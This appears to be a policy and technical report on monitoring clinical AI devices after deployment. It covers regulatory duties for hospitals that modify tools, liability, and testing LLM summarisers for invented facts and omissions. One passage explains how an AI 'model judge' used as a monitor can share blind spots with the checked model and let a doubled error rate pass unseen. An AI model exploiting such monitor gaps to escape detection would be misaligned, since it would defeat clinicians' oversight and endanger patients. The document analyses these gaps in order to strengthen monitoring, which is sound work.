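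A hospital that fixes a badly performing tool itself, without waiting for the manufacturer, may take on the manufacturer's legal obligations. Article 16 of the EU Medical Device Regulation applies these obligations to anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market, or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance. They include technical documentation, clinical evaluation, a quality system, surveillance, enough financial cover for claims and, for most AI devices, certification by a notified body.

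The wording "may affect" makes this a low threshold, which a hospital can meet without making the device worse. Using a tool on children when its stated purpose covers only adults could also be enough, even if the software is unchanged.

Article 25 of the AI Act will add a similar rule. A deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original company stops being the provider of that particular system. The original company must still cooperate and supply the information the new provider needs.

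| Adjustment by the hospital | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a threshold from the range the manufacturer offers | Ordinary use | Ordinary use if the labelling allows it |
| Recalibrate the output in separate software | Unclear; the added software may itself be a device | Unclear |
| Fine-tune the model | Very likely takes on the manufacturer's duties, unless the in-house exemption applies | Probably takes on a manufacturer's duties |
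| Build a model in-house | Exempt from most rules if it meets the conditions of Article 5(5) | Unsettled |

#### Changing a threshold

If the manufacturer offers a range of thresholds and has tested them, choosing one is ordinary use, but the clinical decision is still the hospital's. Suppose the hospital chooses a threshold that raises the haemorrhage tool's specificity from 95% to 97%. False flags drop from 45 to 27 per 1,000 scans, but missed haemorrhages rise from 10 to about 15 if the scores for scans with and without haemorrhage follow bell curves of equal width. The process owner and the clinical director should sign off on that trade-off and retest the tool afterwards.

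The position changes if a technician edits a configuration file to reach a setting that the manufacturer doesn't offer. A hospital can also do this without touching the device. If its messaging system passes on only the flags with the highest scores, the hospital has in effect raised the threshold.

#### Recalibrating outside the device

Recalibration is harder to classify. The sepsis score predicts a 20% risk when only 10% of patients develop sepsis. To correct it, the hospital could write a small program that takes each score from the health record and displays a lower one. This doesn't change the manufacturer's model, but the hospital has made new software that calculates an individual patient's risk, and that looks very much like a medical device.

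It is often simpler for a hospital to change the risk threshold at which staff act than to recalibrate the device. The decisions are the same because recalibration doesn't reorder the patients. If a ward wants to treat patients whose true risk is at least 15%, it can tell staff to act when the displayed risk is at least about 28%. Hospitals routinely write treatment protocols like this, and the software stays as the manufacturer supplied it. However, the displayed percentages remain wrong, so the method fails if doctors use the percentage itself, for example to explain a risk to a patient. It also fails if the manufacturer's instructions set the threshold. The hospital must first rule out successful treatment as the cause of the apparent overestimate.

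#### Fine-tuning the model

Fine-tuning can alter the result for any patient, so a hospital would struggle to argue that it doesn't affect compliance. Many hospitals can't fine-tune anyway, because they don't have the model's parameters or their licence forbids changes. A hospital that fine-tunes would also need more test cases than one site can usually collect in a reasonable time.

Most hospitals are better off giving the manufacturer labelled cases and letting it release a local version, under a change control plan where the law allows one. The manufacturer then stays responsible for the version used on patients.

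In the United States, FDA rules treat anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use as a remanufacturer, with a manufacturer's duties. Fine-tuning seems to qualify, since its purpose is to change performance. State and federal lawmakers may add to these rules. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* describes emerging frameworks that would treat those who "substantially modify" an AI system as developers, and make them jointly liable where both parties contributed to the harm. The law firm raises the question of developer status specifically for academic medical centres and health systems that fine-tune tools for clinical use.

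#### Building a model in-house

Article 5(5) of the EU regulation lets a hospital make and use its own devices without certification. The device must still meet the general safety and performance requirements, and the hospital must:

- make and use the device under a suitable quality management system
- justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance
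- publish a declaration about the device and give information to the authorities on request
- review experience from clinical use and correct problems
- keep the device within its own legal entity and not make it on an industrial scale

The regulation's recitals mention modifying devices as well as making them, so a fine-tuned commercial product might qualify. One product read images from Philips mammography machines poorly even after a threshold change, so a hospital with those machines would have a fair argument that a fine-tuned version qualifies. The argument would fail if a competitor's product read Philips images well.

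Under the exemption, a model that a hospital trained from scratch could receive less outside scrutiny than a commercial one with a few adjusted parameters, because the AI Act's high-risk classification depends on assessment by a notified body, and no notified body assesses in-house devices. The ban on transfer also prevents a large hospital from giving its model to a small neighbouring hospital that couldn't build one.

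In Great Britain, a device that a hospital makes and uses only on its own patients generally falls outside the device regulations, although the NHS's clinical safety standards still apply. The regulations are less explicit than Article 16 about hospitals that modify a commercial device. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA has promised draft guidance by the end of December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices. It would help if the guidance covered changes made by hospitals as well as by manufacturers.

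US law exempts licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers when they make or alter devices solely for their own practice. It is uncertain how far this exemption protects a hospital that runs its own model across several departments. A hospital planning to do this should ask the FDA first.

### Who is liable when a patient is harmed?

Suppose the haemorrhage tool fails to flag a bleed, the scan waits three hours in the queue, and the patient is left disabled. The miss alone proves little, because a tool that works as described also misses some haemorrhages. A claim would depend on why this one was missed, or why nobody had noticed that such misses were becoming more common.

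If a faulty update lowered sensitivity at every hospital, the patient's best claim would probably be against the manufacturer. If the hospital had connected a scanner that the instructions exclude, or raised the threshold beyond the permitted range, the manufacturer would blame the hospital. If the audit had shown 80% sensitivity two months earlier and nobody had acted, the hospital would struggle to defend itself, whatever caused the decline.

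Past court cases give limited guidance on liability. HIT Consultant describes a 2024 analysis of 51 cases about injuries involving software, in which hospitals and manufacturers often shared liability when the software was built into a device. HIT Consultant also says courts haven't settled whether a hospital must act on every AI alert. In the United States, federal law bars most state product liability claims over devices with premarket approval, but generally not over those with a 510(k) clearance, so most manufacturers of AI devices lack that protection.

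A revised Product Liability Directive will make EU law clearer and stricter for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software. While a product is under its manufacturer's control, the manufacturer can be liable for a defect that an update caused or that a safety update would have prevented. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. A hospital that fine-tunes a tool could therefore face claims in which the patient need not prove negligence.

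The UK has no equivalent reform. Medical Protection welcomed the Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink", blamed for risks they can't manage. But it was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendation on updating product liability law. Companies at a techUK meeting in February 2026 shared the concern about clinicians, though they preferred clearer guidance to new legislation. Browne Jacobson expected a legal statement on liability for AI harms and noted that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a patient must claim against a person or an organisation. The NHS guidance warns hospitals not to assume that the developer will bear full liability.

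Opinions differ on how much responsibility doctors should bear. Participants at a Harvard Medical School meeting recommended that clinicians stay legally responsible for patient care and that AI companies accept some of the liability if health systems adopt their tools widely. Holding clinicians responsible is reasonable when they can check the output, as a radiologist can with a head CT, but harder to defend for a risk score whose inputs and recent accuracy they can't see.

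Insurance may not cover the gap. Kumar and Cornacchio (2026), of the consultancy EisnerAmper, report that insurers are still deciding how to handle AI risks and that healthcare organisations are increasingly unsure which of these risks they can insure. They also expect it to become harder to work out what part AI played in an injury, which is another reason to log the AI's version and output for every scan.

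The safer course for a hospital is to audit its AI tools and name a person who must act on bad results. Some hospitals may fear that an audit creates evidence against them, and it can if they ignore the results. But not auditing is also risky. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* argues that the Joint Commission and CHAI guidelines will plausibly affect liability even though they are voluntary, and a patient's lawyer could ask why a hospital did none of the monitoring that its own accrediting body recommends.

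### A workable division of tasks

The arguments above support making one party accountable for each task, based on who can control the outcome, and letting another party do the work where it has better data or more staff.

| Task | Accountable | Who could do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Measure accuracy at one hospital | Hospital | Its radiologists, or a shared regional team |
| Compare accuracy between hospitals | Manufacturer | Independent registry |
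| Choose a threshold within the permitted range | Hospital | Owner and clinical director, with the manufacturer's test results |
| Repair or retrain the model | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, with labelled cases from hospitals |
| Test a new version before release | Manufacturer | Manufacturer or an assurance laboratory |
| Test it locally before use | Hospital | Hospital, or a similar one with the same equipment |
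| Suspend the tool at one hospital | Hospital | Radiologist on duty |
| Withdraw it everywhere | Manufacturer | Manufacturer; the regulator if it refuses |
| Check that manufacturers measure accuracy in use | Regulator | Regulator or notified body |

The first entry is the most debatable because it gives hospitals a task that many can't currently do. But a manufacturer can't measure local accuracy without the hospital's diagnoses, and only the hospital can act immediately to protect its patients when a limit is crossed. Making the hospital accountable is fair only if it can get help with the work, so regional teams and registries matter most for the smallest hospitals. The American Hospital Association asked for training, technical assistance and possibly funding from across the US government, and acknowledged that the FDA can't provide all of it alone.

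Several tasks still have no clear owner:

- **Paying for the reference standard.** Every method of measuring accuracy needs somebody to confirm diagnoses, and neither device law nor the usual payment systems say who bears the cost.
- **Warning about changes to other equipment.** A company that upgrades its scanners' software generally has no specific duty to warn the companies whose AI devices read the images.
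- **Following patients who go elsewhere.** A cancer that a tool missed at one hospital may come to light years later at another, and nobody has to send that diagnosis back.
- **Telling other hospitals.** A hospital that finds a fall in accuracy can inform the manufacturer, but other customers may not hear of it unless the manufacturer or regulator issues a notice.
- **Looking back.** When an audit shows that a tool had been missing disease for six months, it is often unclear who must recheck the old scans, who pays, and who tells the patients.
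- **Orphaned devices.** If a manufacturer closes, nobody has to compare results between the hospitals still using its device.

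## How does the process change for devices built on language models?

The haemorrhage tool gives each scan one score, and a radiologist can say whether the flag was right. A device built on a large language model (LLM), which writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, is harder to check. If it summarises the same patient's notes twice, the two summaries can differ. Both may be acceptable, or one may contain an invented diagnosis. The manufacturer often builds the device on a general-purpose "base model" from another company, and that company can alter or withdraw the model. The hospital still needs a baseline, repeated checks and a named person who must act on bad results, but most of the tests have to change.

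Suppose the example hospital also installs a tool that drafts summaries of patients' notes, and its clinicians use 2,000 of these a month.

### Testing text that has no single right answer

The hospital can start with a fixed set of past records, as it did for the haemorrhage tool. Before anyone runs the tool, two clinicians read each record and list the facts that any safe summary must contain, such as allergies, current medicines and unresolved test results. A reviewer then checks each summary against that list and the full record. The wording and order can vary, as long as the summary includes every listed fact and everything in it has a source in the record.

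Participants in the MHRA's AI Airlock workshop of February 2026 named three kinds of error to look for in summaries: invented information (hallucination), omission of clinically relevant information, and inappropriate emphasis. Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian Directorate of Health, cites an FDA example of invented information, in which a tool that summarises a consultation adds a false diagnosis that nobody had discussed. Inappropriate emphasis is harder to score. For example, a summary might mention a suspected cancer only in its last line, after a paragraph about a sprained ankle.

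The three rates need to stay separate. In this hypothetical comparison, the hospital runs two versions of the tool on the same 200 records:

| Summaries with an error, out of 200 | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | 3 | 14 |
| Omission | 24 | 12 |
| Misplaced emphasis | 13 | 12 |
| Total, if no summary has two kinds | 40 | 38 |

The total improves slightly, but invented facts more than quadruple, and an increase that large would rarely occur by chance. A clinician who knows the patient may notice an omission, but an invented penicillin allergy looks like any other line in the summary and can stay in the record for years. The hospital should also grade each error by the harm it could do, since most omissions will be trivial.

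Running each record only once doesn't show whether the tool fails on the same records every time. Suppose it invents a fact in 2% of its summaries of 100 records. It might fail on the same two records in every run, or it might fail on each of ten records in about one run out of five. A single run would show about two failures in either case. With five runs of each record, the hospital would see the tool fail on the same two records every time in the first case, and would find about seven of the ten vulnerable records in the second. The two patterns call for different repairs, because a record on which the tool always fails probably has some feature that the manufacturer can identify.

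Repeating runs on the same records adds less information than including new patients, though. If half of the variation in errors comes from differences between records, running 100 records five times each produces 500 summaries but only about as much information as 167 summaries of different patients. A hospital with limited reviewing time should usually add more records before more runs.

The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 lists related tests, including repeated runs, paraphrased inputs, reordered inputs and long conversations, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). For open-ended outputs, the FDA paper suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. The second comparison seems fairer for summaries, because doctors' summaries also leave things out.

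### Can a second model do the checking?

A fixed set cannot show how the tool performs on this month's patients, so clinicians also have to check a random sample of summaries from routine use. By the earlier sample size formula, they need about 390 summaries to detect a rise in invented facts from 2% of summaries to 4%. If a clinician needs ten minutes to compare each summary with the full record, the check takes 65 hours.

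Manufacturers therefore want a second language model (a "model judge") to do most of the annotation. Innolitics suggests having clinicians annotate 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, then training a judge on their annotations to handle the rest. It has proposed that engineers and radiologists audit the judge against an acceptance rate above 95%, and that another model also check the judge. Innolitics builds such judges for clients, so it has an interest in regulators accepting them. The FDA's paper leaves room for the idea but calls for independent reviewers, and says its expectations for them "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM."

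An agreement rate of 95% is a weak standard when errors are rare. If 2% of summaries contain an invented fact, a judge that passes every summary will agree with the clinicians 98% of the time without catching any of the errors. The hospital should instead ask what share of faulty summaries the judge catches and what share of sound ones it wrongly flags.

Suppose those figures are 80% and 5%. Of the month's 2,000 summaries, 40 contain an invented fact. The judge flags 32 of these and 98 of the others, 130 in all. Taken at face value, this gives an error rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true one. The hospital can correct for the judge's mistakes:

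true rate = (flagged rate − false flag rate) ÷ (share caught − false flag rate)

The estimated share of faulty summaries here is (6.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 2%. The judge also cuts the number of summaries clinicians read from 2,000 to 130, but it misses eight faulty ones, which nobody rereads.

The correction fails if the judge's own accuracy changes. Workshop participants saw practical value in model judges but warned that a judge may share blind spots with the system it evaluates. Suppose a new version of the base model makes a new kind of error in 40 more summaries a month, such as attributing a relative's illness to the patient, and the judge misses all of them. The judge would then flag about 128 summaries instead of 130, so the monitoring chart would show almost no change even though the true error rate had doubled.

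A judge built on a different company's model should share fewer of these weaknesses, though it may still have learned from much of the same text. It is safer for clinicians to keep reading a random sample that includes summaries the judge has passed, and for the hospital to retest the judge on stored, clinician-graded summaries whenever either model changes, since a supplier can update the judge's base model too.

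### NHS Safe Summarisation and the layers that can change

The workshop's main case was NHS Safe Summarisation, a tool that writes structured summaries from electronic health records for clinicians. MHRA describes several layers at which developers can change such a tool, and participants judged the changes differently.

| Layer | Example of a change | Participants' view |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Switch to the supplier's newer version | Higher risk; in most cases probably outside a change plan |
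| Instructions and workflow | Reword the instruction on how to list medicines | Lower risk; a plan might cover it if the change is documented and performance stays within set bounds |
| Information supplied to the model | Add a trusted policy or guideline | Could improve quality, but probably needs structured evaluation |
| Settings | Allow less variation in wording | No separate view recorded |

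A change in one layer can alter how the others work, so the amount of edited code is a poor measure of the effect on patients. When the model is replaced, for example, an instruction that stopped the old model from inventing doses might have no effect on the new one, or might make it leave doses out.

This helps explain why a new base model fits badly into a predetermined change control plan, which has to describe each change in advance. The device manufacturer writes its own instructions and can roughly predict their effects. When another company retrains the base model, the manufacturer may not know what changed, and any summary could come out differently. A plan that allowed "newer versions" would authorise changes before anyone had seen them.

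The process could arguably be more flexible. The manufacturer could fix the test set, the three error rates and their limits in advance, and any new base model would have to pass the test. But the test could miss rare, dangerous errors. Even if 300 summaries contain no dangerous invention, the true rate could be as high as 1%, which is 20 a month at the example hospital. This plan would be easier to defend for a tool whose outputs clinicians reliably check than for one that advises patients.

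### When the supplier changes or withdraws the base model

If a device needs new authorisation to change its base model, the supplier's timetable for retiring the old model can create a safety problem. An ordinary 510(k) review typically takes more than five months. If the supplier gave 90 days' notice, a US manufacturer that started testing on the first day would probably still be waiting for the FDA when its device stopped working.

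Much therefore depends on the manufacturer's contract with the base model's supplier. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate notice of changes and version pinning, under which the supplier keeps running a named version until an agreed date. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds audit rights, incident response and contingency planning. The hospital is not a party to that contract, so it should ask the manufacturer which base model the device uses, how long the supplier has promised to keep it available, and what happens after that. The hospital's inventory should record the base model's version as well as the device's.

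A supplier might also change a model without telling anyone. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to detect this. If a manufacturer reruns 200 cases a night and normally finds about 10 errors, an alarm set at 20 errors would go off by chance about once a year. If the error rate rose from 5% to 12%, the alarm would usually go off within two nights. Detecting a smaller rise would require a CUSUM chart, and the test would miss a change that affected only a type of patient not included in the 200 cases.

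If a new version performs badly, the tool may have to go back to the previous model, a different AI version or no AI at all. Workshop participants thought a change plan should define when this would happen and how users would be told, and that a rollback for safety reasons should inform post-market surveillance. Many doubted that going back to no AI was realistic, since staffing and routines adapt to the tool. For example, a ward that has planned its clinics around AI-written summaries cannot easily find the time for staff to write them again.

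### Clinicians may check less carefully over time

NHS Safe Summarisation lets clinicians edit each summary, add information and rate its quality. Workshop participants questioned whether this would keep working as a safeguard, because people review less thoroughly as they grow to trust a system. They attributed this decline to the combination of the tool, the setting and work pressure rather than to a fault in individual clinicians, and they held manufacturers responsible for designs that keep review meaningful.

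If clinicians correct fewer of the tool's errors, patients could be affected more than by most software updates. Suppose the example hospital's tool invents a fact in 40 summaries a month, and clinicians at first correct 36 of them. If they later correct only 24, the number of invented facts that reach the record rises from 4 a month to 16, even though the tool has not changed.

Participants suggested watching for shorter review times and fewer ratings as signs that staff are checking summaries less carefully, but warned that both have other explanations. Staff may read faster because the summaries have improved, or stop giving ratings because nobody responds to them. Edit counts have the same weakness. A more direct check is for a second clinician to reread a random sample of summaries that colleagues have approved and count the remaining errors. This measures how well the tool and its users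 perform together, which is what matters to the patient.

### The FDA's questions about monitoring

The most prominent regulatory document on these devices so far is the FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, dated 18 August 2026. It is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy. It contains 26 questions, and the FDA took comments until 19 October.

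The paper proposes grading risk separately by how independently the software acts and by how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output. It also proposes testing the finished device somewhat as doctors are tested, first with standardised exercises and then with confirmation in realistic or real care. The results would serve as a baseline, and the manufacturer would repeat the tests after a change to the model, its instructions or its documents.

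The paper describes three ways to monitor devices after sale: repeating the standardised tests periodically, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for declining performance. It asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work, and Hall Render notes that the FDA recognises these agents would also need evaluation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also wants to know how to divide the monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others. The options for handling changes to a device range from a note in the manufacturer's own quality system to FDA authorisation before release.

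Under a separate proposal, a company that supplies a base model could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file on it, covering such things as known failures, results for subgroups and commitments to announce updates. Device manufacturers could then refer to the file in their submissions. Suppliers may have little reason to take part, and the FDA asks what would make such files useful. A commitment to announce updates would be more useful to hospitals than most of the other contents, but only if it were binding.

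The most contested question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before sale tests one version of a device on one group of patients, while monitoring finds failures that nobody could have predicted. The arithmetic partly supports this argument. If a tool makes a dangerous error in one summary out of 2,000, a test on 1,000 summaries has a 39% chance of including at least one. In use at 50 hospitals like the one in the example, the tool would make about 50 such errors a month.

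But those errors are found only if someone looks for them. If clinicians carefully reviewed 1,000 of the 100,000 summaries each month, they would see one such error every two months on average. Meanwhile, patients would bear the risk that the study before sale was meant to reduce. The trade also needs an enforceable duty to monitor, which US law does not generally impose. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA's post-market ideas may require new legal powers. She explains that under the current quality rules, a design change prompts new verification after release, but a generative device's performance may drift even when its design has not changed. She adds that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

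The FDA has little experience with such products. Mesko counted AI devices in September 2026 and found none that uses generative AI. However, Innolitics says that UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, has a narrow language-model function that clinicians supervise. The two sources may disagree because they use different definitions, since Innolitics also says that UpDoc has a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. That design avoids much of the difficulty because the manufacturer can test the protocol like ordinary software.

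Formal policy may not come soon. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance followed years later.

### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Patients, care providers and device companies all commented, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

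Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of devices built on language models. Their reason, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, is that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. This argument is persuasive for the base model, which a hospital cannot inspect or repair. It is less persuasive for accuracy at a particular hospital, because finding a fact the device invented requires reading the patient's record, which the hospital holds. The providers' position would work best if manufacturers had to pay for that record review.

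Business groups mostly want flexibility. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device manufacturers, base-model companies and healthcare systems, supports the two risk scales but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. It fears that sharp category boundaries would lead manufacturers to design around the boundaries instead of the risks. It also prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency". Such tests make sense for updates, because a hospital needs to know whether the new version still lists medicines correctly, and a general score could hide a decline in that task.

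In the FDA's 2025 consultation on real-world performance, the device industry trade group AdvaMed opposed prescriptive new monitoring requirements and said the existing quality rules already provide robust mechanisms, MedTech Dive reports. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed had likewise argued that the agency's powers were sufficient after the FDA's first advisory meeting on generative AI in November 2024, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways. The existing rules do oblige manufacturers to investigate complaints, but a busy doctor who does not notice an invented fact will not complain about it.

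The FDA is considering whether tools that patients use directly carry more risk, because patients may be less able to tell when an output is wrong. The Chamber objects to presuming that they do, and argues that the risk depends on the safeguards between the output and a clinical decision. Even by that test, many of these tools would rate as riskier, since often no clinician sees the output before the patient acts on it. They are also harder to monitor. There are no clinicians' edits to count, so the manufacturer would have to sample conversations and find out what patients did next. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation.

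### Tools that device law does not cover

These proposals apply only to software classed as a medical device. Hall Render notes that clinical documentation and workflow support may fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction, and Innolitics says the same may be true of AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a note. FDA guidance also leaves some patient summaries outside device regulation. If a tool isn't regulated as a device, its manufacturer has no duty under device law to report malfunctions, run post-market surveillance or seek permission for a new base model. NHS Safe Summarisation went through a programme for AI medical devices, so a similar tool could get much closer scrutiny in one country than in another.

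An AI scribe can make the same errors whether or not it is regulated as a medical device. If it records "no chest pain" for a patient who described chest pain, the next doctor may rely on that record. In England the hospital must still manage clinical risk under DCB0160, but elsewhere a hospital's own process may be the only check.

Most hospitals could manage a modest version. Before installation, the example hospital could run a scribe several times on 50 recorded consultations whose patients have agreed to this use, and count the three kinds of error. After that, a clinician could compare 20 notes a month with their recordings, which takes a few hours. If a year's 240 notes contained no dangerous errors, the true rate of such errors would probably be below about 1.3%. That could still mean many dangerous errors from a tool that writes thousands of notes, so the hospital also needs an easy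 way for staff to report errors and a contract that requires notice before the base model changes.

The hospital should also reread the product description at every update. An update may give a scribe that only recorded what people said a feature that suggests a diagnosis or a change of dose, which may make the software a medical device. The supplier should settle with the regulator whether it does before releasing the feature, and the hospital can keep the feature switched off until it has seen the answer.

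## Do hospitals carry out this monitoring, and what have they found?

In surveys, most US hospitals that use predictive models say they check at least some of them after installation. The surveys don't show how often they check, or whether anyone compares the output with a reference standard. The problems that the Mayo Clinic has reported from its imaging programme were mostly missing output and users' mistakes rather than falling accuracy. Neither Mayo nor the NHS pilot described below measured whether patients did better.

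### What US hospitals report

The best figures come from a federally funded technology supplement to the American Hospital Association's annual survey. It goes to the chief executive of every US hospital, and the chief information officer usually answers it. Between April and September 2024, 2,253 non-federal general hospitals responded, a response rate of 51%. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of them used predictive models in their health-record software.

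The survey asked what share of these models the hospital had evaluated on its own data for accuracy, for bias, and for "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". For accuracy, 82% of hospitals had evaluated at least a few models and 71% had evaluated most or all. After installation, 79% had monitored at least a few and 58% had monitored most or all. Another 18% did not know whether their hospital did this monitoring, although the survey goes to the person who should know most about the hospital's technology.

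| US hospitals using predictive models, 2024 | Evaluated most or all for accuracy | Monitored most or all after installation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 75% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 65% |
| Rural | 60% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital group | 76% | 62% |

Small hospitals monitor less than large ones, but the gap between independent hospitals and those in a group is twice as wide. A small hospital in a group can probably use the group's data staff. The table covers only hospitals with predictive models, which 37% of independent hospitals had, compared with 86% of those in groups.

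Other analyses of the same survey give similar totals. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* also puts monitoring at 58%. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, put it at 53%, probably in part because they included hospitals whose models run outside the record software. They also found that 33% of hospitals did none of the three checks for most of their models, and that 28% of those hospitals were already using a language model in their record software.

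Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Health Affairs*, analysed the 2023 survey, to which 2,425 hospitals responded. The survey asked about testing but not about monitoring after installation. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, about 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those had evaluated them for accuracy. The often-quoted 61% probably refers to hospitals that had evaluated most or all of their models, since Chang and colleagues give 63% for "most or all" and 80% for "any" for 2023.

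### Why the true rate is probably lower

These percentages are a poor guide to how many hospitals carry out recurring validation. A hospital could truthfully say it monitors all its models if somebody looked at each one once, a month after installation. The accuracy question has a similar weakness because it doesn't distinguish tests done before the model went live from tests done afterward.

The survey also doesn't fit AI medical devices well. It includes models for billing and scheduling, which are not medical devices, and it asks about models that show their output in the health record, whereas many imaging tools send theirs to the image archive. The 2025 survey did ask about imaging. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 55% of 2,203 hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images, but their analysis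 has no monitoring figures.

People who work in the field tend to give a more pessimistic account than the survey. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, write that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, say that many radiology tools have only limited mechanisms for monitoring. Neither claim is based on a count of hospitals. Both can be consistent with the survey if much of what hospitals call monitoring is a one-time or informal check.

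Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that, in the 2023 data, hospitals that built their own models tested them more often than hospitals that used their record supplier's models. Patients need the reverse, because a hospital that builds a model already knows its weaknesses. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals made more than one person or group accountable for evaluation, most commonly a dedicated committee (66%). Sharing accountability this way may reflect careful oversight, or it may leave nobody in particular responsible for acting on a bad result.

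The US percentages don't apply to Europe or the UK, where hospitals buy different products under different rules. The interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* lists a British standard for health AI and an evidence framework from England's health-technology assessor among the documents that call for monitoring. But the NHS pilot team describes monitoring in practice as often manual, reactive and ad hoc.

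### Mayo Clinic: daily, weekly and yearly checks

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how Mayo monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it developed itself. Most of them outline organs or process images for a person to review, and together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Mayo began installing them in 2019 but started monitoring them in earnest only in spring 2024. The work happens at three intervals:

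- **Daily:** software emails IT staff when a run fails or uses too much memory, and clinicians report errors through the hospital's ordinary IT ticket system.
- **Weekly:** the AI team checks run counts, failures, scanner settings and patient characteristics, partly with control charts. An alert also appears when an unfamiliar scanner model sends images.
- **Yearly:** the team reviews each algorithm's results and asks its users for feedback, as the radiology AI committee requires.

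Mayo found two of the faults with its simplest measurement, a weekly email listing how often each algorithm ran. The count had dropped to zero for two algorithms. One maps nerve fibres on brain MRI. Technologists had renamed a scan series, so the routing software no longer recognised it. The other outlined the prostate for radiotherapy planning, and a change in the computer architecture had cut it off from its images. Mayo retired the prostate tool because its users already had an alternative.

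One algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, had a monthly failure rate that rose through much of 2024 while the running average stayed below 5%. Staff reported individual failures, but each looked unique. Only the annual review, which pooled the failures, linked most of them to new photon-counting CT scanners, and then to the large images and thin slices that these scanners often produce. When the algorithm worked, specialists finished an outline in a median of 19 minutes, compared with 44 minutes without it. Failed runs often took more than an hour to stop, so staff sometimes waited longer for a failed run than they would have needed to outline the arteries by hand.

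| Algorithm | What monitoring showed | What Mayo did |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve-fibre mapping | No runs after a scan series changed its name | Ran it on request, then changed the routing rules |
| Prostate outlining | No runs after a change in computer architecture | Retired it |
| Head and neck arteries | Failures on large, thin-slice images | Stopped sending it such images and developed a new model |
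| Body composition | Far more user approvals than expected | Corrected a new user who was approving results by mistake, and improved the training material |
| Matching PET scans to CT or MRI | Users valued it but wanted it to cover more tracers | Kept it and gave the extension priority |

In each of these cases, the algorithm's output was missing or someone used it wrongly. None involved output becoming less accurate, but that doesn't show that accuracy held up, because Mayo looked most closely at run counts and failures, and those were the faults it found. Mayo can measure accuracy for three of its algorithms by comparing their outlines with specialists' corrected versions, but the paper doesn't report how accuracy changed over time.

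The results are still relevant to commercial devices. The haemorrhage tool could stop receiving images in the same way if a technologist renamed a scan series, and the example hospital's 48-hour limit on missing flags should catch that kind of fault. If the repair required a new model, it would take longer than at Mayo, because only the manufacturer could supply one.

### Two NHS trusts: a pilot on stored images

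Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform at two large NHS trusts. The platform processes images inside each hospital and shares only summary results. In a simulation that did not affect patient care, the researchers ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on stored images, 898 at one site and 564 at the other. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

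The first of the platform's three monitors looked for unusual images and flagged 78 of the 898 at the first site (8.7%). Most of the flagged images had a visible quality problem, usually poor positioning. But the researchers had set the alarm threshold using the same images, slightly above their 90th percentile, so the monitor was almost certain to flag a little under 10% of them, whatever their quality.

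The second monitor used CUSUM charts to check whether each tool reported a finding more or less often than expected for patients of that age and sex. It raised four alarms. One tool reported a type of lung shadowing more often than expected and two changes in the aorta less often, and the other reported masses in the centre of the chest more often. Nobody established whether the tools had become less accurate. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not adjust for running many charts. If each of the two tools had 20 findings, with separate charts for increases and decreases, the 80 charts would produce about four alarms by chance alone.

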